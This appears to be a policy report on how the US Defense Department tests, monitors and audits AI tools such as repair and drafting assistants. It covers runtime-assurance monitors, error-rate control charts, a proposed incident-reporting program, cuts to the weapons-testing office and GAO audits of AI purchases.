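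A person should approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as sending a bidder confidential information or submitting a soldier's evaluation to a promotion board, before the agent takes it. The approval screen should show the exact action and the records behind it, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. If people have to approve hundreds of trivial steps a day, they will soon approve them without reading, so the office should require approval only for the steps that matter.

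### A monitor that can take over

The Department of Defense guidebook describes a more elaborate form of protection called runtime assurance. This method runs a learned model that performs well on average but sometimes fails badly alongside a simpler, more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses in real time which output to use. For example, a learned controller might fly a drone until a monitor detects a dangerous descent and hands control to a basic autopilot.

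The guidebook suggests four questions for the decision module:

- Is the system in a state that was rare or absent in training?
- Is the input unlike the examples used to develop the model?
- Is the output outside the range seen during development?
- Would a tiny change in the input change the output?

Testers have to check that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the system switches to the alternative in time, and that the alternative can do the task. They also have to look for harmful interactions between these parts. The guidebook warns that the added components create new ways for the system to fail and can make the cause of a problem harder to find.

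Some office and depot work suits this design. The monitor for a repair assistant can compare each torque value with the official table and show the mechanic the original page if they differ. An ordering program can fall back on a fixed reorder rule. These tools also have an advantage over a drone, which can't stop in midair, because an order can usually wait until someone has looked at it.

The design works badly when nobody can write a simple test for a wrong answer. A monitor can measure a drone's height, but it can't determine whether "helped to maintain 12 trucks" understates a sergeant's work or whether a bid should be assigned a weakness. Language also has no clear normal range, since people constantly phrase ordinary questions in new ways. A second language model could judge the text, but it would be neither simple nor fully trustworthy.

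In office work, the dependable alternative is often a person, and the guidebook tells testers to examine that person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias. Suppose the assistant gives 2,000 brake answers with an error rate of 1%, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct answers. The monitor sends 117 answers to an expert, and only 18 of them are wrong. After a few weeks of mostly false alarms, the expert may start to approve flagged answers with little checking.

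### Watching for trouble in daily use

Monitoring begins with logs. For each answer, the log should hold the same details a contracting office needs for a bid protest, such as the model version and the retrieved passages. For an agent, it should also record each action and who approved it. These records often contain personal or sensitive data, so the office has to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

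Audits measure the error rate. Each week, experts grade a random sample of answers, including those that drew no complaint. They plot the share of errors on a chart with an alarm limit, a method that factories have long used to spot a machine drifting out of adjustment. A common limit is three standard errors above the normal rate:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the normal error rate p is 3% and the weekly sample n is 200, the limit is 6.6%, so 14 or more errors trigger an alarm. If the error rate stayed at 3%, a false alarm would occur about once every six years. If the rate jumped to 10%, the chart would have a 94% chance of showing it in the first week. But if it doubled to 6%, the chance would be only about 32% a week, and an alarm would take about three weeks on average. A second rule, such as an alarm after several weeks in a row above the normal rate, would help catch smaller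 changes.

Grading 200 answers a week at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is reasonable for brake repairs but excessive for job descriptions. The office should mark every change of model, manual or instructions on the chart so that it can see what preceded a rise. If a language model does the grading, the office should also keep using the same version of that model, because changing the grader may move the chart.

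User reports take less effort and can reveal a serious fault within hours, but they can't replace the sample because users miss errors. A rise in reports may mean that the tool has got worse, more people are using it or the report button is easier to find. The office can also ask the tool the same few questions every night. A sudden shift in the answers may reveal a model change that the supplier didn't announce.

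### Incident reports and faster deployment in the House bill

A depot that discovers a dangerous fault needs a way to warn others that use the same model. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a set of draft provisions from May 2026, would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include unintended operational, safety or security harm, operation outside approved limits, and serious loss of performance in real or realistic conditions. Near misses would count if they could foreseeably have caused significant harm. An incorrect brake torque value that a mechanic caught in time would probably qualify, but a dull award citation would not.

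A designated official would decide whether each report needs a local, program-level or department-wide response. For the two higher levels, the official would coordinate steps such as retesting or restrictions on use. A department-wide problem would also require a written plan, and operational use could continue only after someone confirmed that any fixes in the plan were in place. The department would report the number of incidents and the main trends to Congress each year from 2027 to 2031. Those counts would not be error rates, because they would leave out how often people used the tools without trouble.

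The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that no comparable federal program exists, but calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and says it is unclear who would have to report. Wiley adds that the draft protects people who report in good faith only from punishment based on "that report alone". That could matter to a contractor whose report reveals its own mistake. Wiley, which advises contractors, suggests that companies may become more reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

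Another provision would require CDAO to create a framework for rapid deployment. The provision repeats the 30-day target for models on platforms that serve many parts of the department, a description that fits GenAI.mil. The framework would include security tests, continuous monitoring and a registry of each system's version history, performance and compliance. If CDAO gave them access, offices could use the registry to see when a model had changed.

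The House Armed Services Committee's draft requires CDAO to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update systems, and to report annually on progress toward the 30-day goal. It requires no similar report on error rates. The framework would have to follow existing test rules, but the department's operational-testing manual for AI excludes generative models. A separate provision calls for periodic reviews and for procedures for fielding systems after material changes to their models or data, but it covers only weapons and systems that influence the use of force.

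The bill has changed since May. The version that the committee reported in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), puts the incident program in Section 1502 and the deployment framework in Section 1523. It also lists a pilot program on authenticating human authorization for "consequential actions", which could help show whether a person really approved an agent's step. The House's record of the text it passed in July refers to the section of the US Code that the draft had assigned to the incident program, so the program probably survived.

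According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version had stalled eight days earlier, when a vote to move toward debate failed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute unrelated to AI. In *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, Lee (2026) describes another obstacle, the House's decision to tie its bill to a contested voter identification measure.

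In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. The previous year's act became law on December 18, so this isn't unusually late, but Congress could still rewrite or drop both AI provisions. CDAO could set up a version registry and a way to report incidents on GenAI.mil without waiting for the vote.

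## Who does the testing, and what auditors have found

Someone has to run the saved questions, grade the weekly samples and practice the rollbacks that keep a repair assistant's test results valid. The organizations that know most about the tool usually want it to succeed, while the more independent ones often lack data, money or staff. GAO published three relevant audits between December 2025 and June 2026, two on weapon systems and one on AI purchases across the government.

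### Who could test a tool

| Tester | What it can see | Its interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| The depot or program office | Real questions, the manuals and finished repairs, but not how the supplier trained the model | It wants the tool in use, though it also suffers from the errors |
| The supplier | The model, its training data and coming changes, but not the finished repairs unless the depot shares them | It wants to sell the tool and keep the contract |
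| CDAO | Every model on GenAI.mil and probably how people use them, but not what happens to a truck afterward | It runs the portal and has orders to spread AI quickly |
| A service's operational test agency | Typical users at work, plus whatever data the program supplies | It has no product to defend, but it depends on programs for money and data |
| The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Records and data that the services must share | It advises the secretary and Congress, and doesn't buy or build the systems |

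The depot knows the work best, but a manager who has promised mechanics an assistant by spring may grade the tool generously. A test agency has less reason to be generous, but acquisition programs control much of what it needs. Air Force and Navy officials told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that testers rely on programs to pay for digital tools. Army testers must get data through the program manager. In some cases, the Air Force negotiated for an extra year to get data and models from a contractor.

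These problems often begin before anyone signs a contract. Officials from nearly half of the eight weapon programs GAO reviewed said they had not asked testers for advice on their acquisition strategies. For a repair assistant, the planning stage before the contract is the best time to secure access to old model versions, notice of changes and permission to run repeated tests.

DOT&E has stronger legal powers. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the military departments must report test results to the director, give the director access to records and data, and admit observers to tests on request. The director can advise on developmental testing but can't conduct it. These powers are of little use for a drafting assistant that never undergoes an operational test.

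Testing work could be divided according to what each organization can observe. The depot would collect questions and check repairs, the supplier would announce changes, and CDAO would run general tests on every new model. A service test agency would draw its own sample for the few tools that could injure someone or decide a career, and owners would test the rest themselves.

### The cuts to the Director's office

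On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It also ended contractor support within seven days and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

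DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian positions at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026, authorized positions had partly recovered, to 45. The office's list of programs to oversee shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

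There were about 2.1 programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026. This ratio is only a rough guide to the workload, because the positions include administrative staff, leave out military staff and were not all filled. But it suggests that the shorter list did not make up for the lost staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from interviews. The remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs, for example in electronic warfare. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff had less secure space for classified work.

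Staff told GAO that these losses made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. As Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out, this is a risk, but GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should require oversight of more kinds of programs, whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

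The department's general argument is reasonable, since an office can do unnecessary work and delay useful equipment. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. Hegseth was also open about the tradeoff in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But the memo doesn't list the redundant functions or show how the department arrived at the savings. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, and by May 2026 the department had missed the deadline.

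Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. In an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the department was not meeting this requirement and urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

The new director, Amy Henninger, took office in March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reports that she promised "automation everywhere" at a Senate hearing in July 2025, though not at the expense of live testing. Automation could take over routine work such as rerunning saved questions, but it is less help to someone who doesn't know a field well enough to judge the results.

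### What the cuts mean for office tools

The cuts probably make little direct difference to a repair or drafting assistant, because DOT&E would rarely have overseen one. They matter more for large business systems like the Army's personnel system.

The reorganization of DOT&E could also delay the extension of its AI testing manual to generative models. According to Military Times, it eliminated the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which seems a natural office to write the extension. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E urged the department to recruit and keep people with skills in software, data analysis and AI.

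In the summer of 2026, the office also removed its annual reports from its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible for weapons, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the finding that a personnel system had confusing error messages. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still accessible on the department's site on August 17, although the links to them were gone, and it published links to copies.

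### The audit of test policy

The December 2025 audit gives some support to people who think the department tests weapons too slowly. GAO found that testing often reveals problems late, after a program has committed itself to an optimistic schedule. It compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies:

- Testers help plan the program from the start.
- Teams build and test in short cycles, beginning with a minimum viable product, the simplest version that users would find worth having.
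- Testers use digital twins, which are computer models of a particular product, and digital threads, which link data about it from design onward.
- Users give feedback throughout, under an agreement that sets out how.

The policies partly reflected these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omitted them for major programs and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Major programs and the middle tier together account for most spending on weapons. GAO also found no evidence that the eight programs it examined had used the practices in their testing.

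In 12 of its 13 recommendations, GAO asked the Department of Defense and each of the three military departments to make the same three changes: give testers a say in acquisition strategies, test in repeated cycles with digital tools, and write user agreements into test plans. The thirteenth would also put the testers' role into acquisition policy.

The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected user agreements because its policy already tells programs to work with fleet operators when deciding what to test. GAO replied that this was not the same as a process for getting feedback throughout testing. The department and the Navy also objected that the audit unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO said it had not intended to do so and clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programs discover late.

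All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The department and the Air Force planned to revise their test policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy by the end of 2027. The changes to acquisition policy were due by January 2028. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not addressed any of the 13.

Most of the four practices suit office tools well. Early involvement may matter even more for a commercial language model, because a buyer may have little power to demand test access after signing the contract. The equivalent of a digital twin is a test copy with the same model, instructions and documents, which is much easier to make than an accurate simulation of an aircraft. User feedback can show whether mechanics want shorter answers or more manuals, but not how often the assistant is wrong.

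Better test policies would still not cover most office tools, because they aren't acquisition programs. The November 2025 overhaul of weapons buying may also conflict with GAO's advice. Under the overhaul, the department must modernize its test facilities but also reduce test oversight. GAO finished its draft before the overhaul and did not assess the overhaul's effects.

### What agencies learned from buying AI

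The third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), comes closer to office work. It examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, which involved 44 contracts and agreements. The Defense Department's four purchases were the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT, the Maven image-analysis system, a targeting system for combat vehicles and an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is.

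Officials from all four agencies and the Commerce Department had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. They also struggled to find technical experts, define requirements, secure rights to data, predict costs and buy quickly enough. Staff at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, said that AI services vary too much for well-defined universal tests to exist yet.

The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables that the contracts did not clearly define. They began adding performance measures to later contracts, and gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

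The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a similar problem with a generative AI tool that helped communities write plans for natural disasters. To save time, FEMA used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. After the award, it therefore couldn't require the supplier to run tests that would have improved the tool. A depot that buys a repair assistant through an existing software contract could face the same problem.

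Suppliers sometimes include tools that no one required. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, acquired software for tracking building and equipment maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. A tester working from a table of requirements would have no reason to test such a chatbot, because the table would not mention it.

USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to several commercial models, is a more useful example for GenAI.mil. GSA repeatedly runs a set of performance tests on the models, and officials told GAO that the results help them decide whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. CDAO could test each model on GenAI.mil the same way.

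GAO also describes M-25-22, a White House memo on buying AI that is separate from the memo on high-impact uses. M-25-22 encourages agencies to test a product before awarding a contract. In independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the supplier can't access and that closely resembles the data used in practice.

### What agencies did not write down

None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned. FEMA staff found that an image-analysis tool had trouble telling different kinds of homes apart, and told the supplier, but did not document the advice. FEMA kept the supplier for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere could have used the tool without knowing its weakness. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool whose improvements did not justify its cost. It kept no record of the lessons, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose.

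The Defense Department's policies did not require such records as of September 2025. This matters for GenAI.mil because NIPRGPT was an earlier attempt at much the same thing, and a record of its common errors and the questions people asked would have been a good start for a test set. The lessons GAO attributes to the department come mostly from Maven.

GAO recommended that each agency collect lessons, including effective contract clauses, and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, promised to finish by July 31, 2026, and Veterans Affairs aimed for August 1. The Defense Department agreed in a single sentence and gave no date.

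GAO had already warned about AI purchases in a June 2023 audit, whose title stated that the department needed "Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions". A year before that, the department had told CDAO to develop an acquisition toolkit with standard language for solicitations, criteria for evaluating AI, and contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. With those clauses, a contracting officer buying a repair assistant would not have to write the test terms from scratch, but the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

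GAO had to work with officials to choose its four cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, because the department has no public inventory of its AI uses. The list probably counts programs and projects rather than individual tools, since 100,000 agents have been reported on GenAI.mil. An outside auditor can't draw a fair sample of office tools without a list of them.

### How an auditor might examine the repair assistant

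In June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, GAO published a framework for holding agencies accountable for their AI. Its four parts are governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor could apply them to the depot's repair assistant.

| Part | Question for the depot | How the auditor could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who is responsible for the assistant, and who can switch it off? | Ask that person to show how, and when they last practiced |
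| Data | Are the manuals complete and current? | Get recent changes from the publishing office and look for them in the collection |
| Performance | How often is the assistant wrong? | Regrade a random sample of the test answers |
| Monitoring | Does the depot notice when the assistant gets worse? | Compare the dates of model changes with the dates of retests |

Regrading can change the picture considerably. Suppose the depot reports 12 wrong answers out of 400, an error rate of 3%. The auditor gives an expert 100 of the 388 answers that the depot marked correct, and the expert finds four errors. If the rest are similar, the depot missed about 16 errors in all:

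(12 + 0.04 × 388) / 400 = 6.9%

The true error rate on the test could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%, because four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The auditor still has good reason to question the 3%. A review of the depot's paperwork alone would not have revealed the problem.

An audit of this kind takes time and mainly covers past work. FEMA had already retired both of its tools in the sample by the time GAO published its findings on the four agencies. Audits are therefore better at showing whether an office tests properly than at catching current errors, such as a wrong torque value.

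### The proposals from CNAS

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective* in March 2025, before these three audits. The paper is mainly about military AI and autonomous systems in combat, but several of its proposals would also help with office tools. Some later measures resemble these proposals, although that doesn't show that CNAS influenced them.

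| Proposal | Closest development by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify systems that need special attention by their characteristics, without relying on a broad definition of AI | Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act will set levels of assessment by risk, which is a related idea |
| Turn principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can check | Section 1533 requires performance standards, but not specifically for those principles |
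| Require suppliers to disclose how they designed a system and which parts use AI | CDAO's standard contract clauses were still unfinished in September 2025 |
| Have developers, testers and operators work together early and keep revising the measures | GAO recommended similar changes, which the department plans to make by January 2028 |
| Share examples of good testing | The department has agreed to collect lessons from AI purchases |
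| Give testers common, validated simulation tools | A House draft for fiscal 2027 would create a repository of test assets |

The last match is weak because the House Armed Services Committee's draft has not become law, and the central list it describes, of facilities that could test weapons and new technologies, wouldn't give testers a shared simulation. For office tools, a shared set of test files and a safe copy of the ordering system would be more useful than either the list or a simulation.

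The disclosure proposal may be the most valuable one for a depot. CNAS wants contracts to prevent "hidden AI", meaning AI that users and testers don't know is there. A supplier could add a language model to maintenance software in a routine update, much as GSA received a chatbot it hadn't requested. Unless the contract required the supplier to disclose the change, the depot might keep running tests designed for software that gives the same answer every time, and treat a single pass as proof that the update worked.
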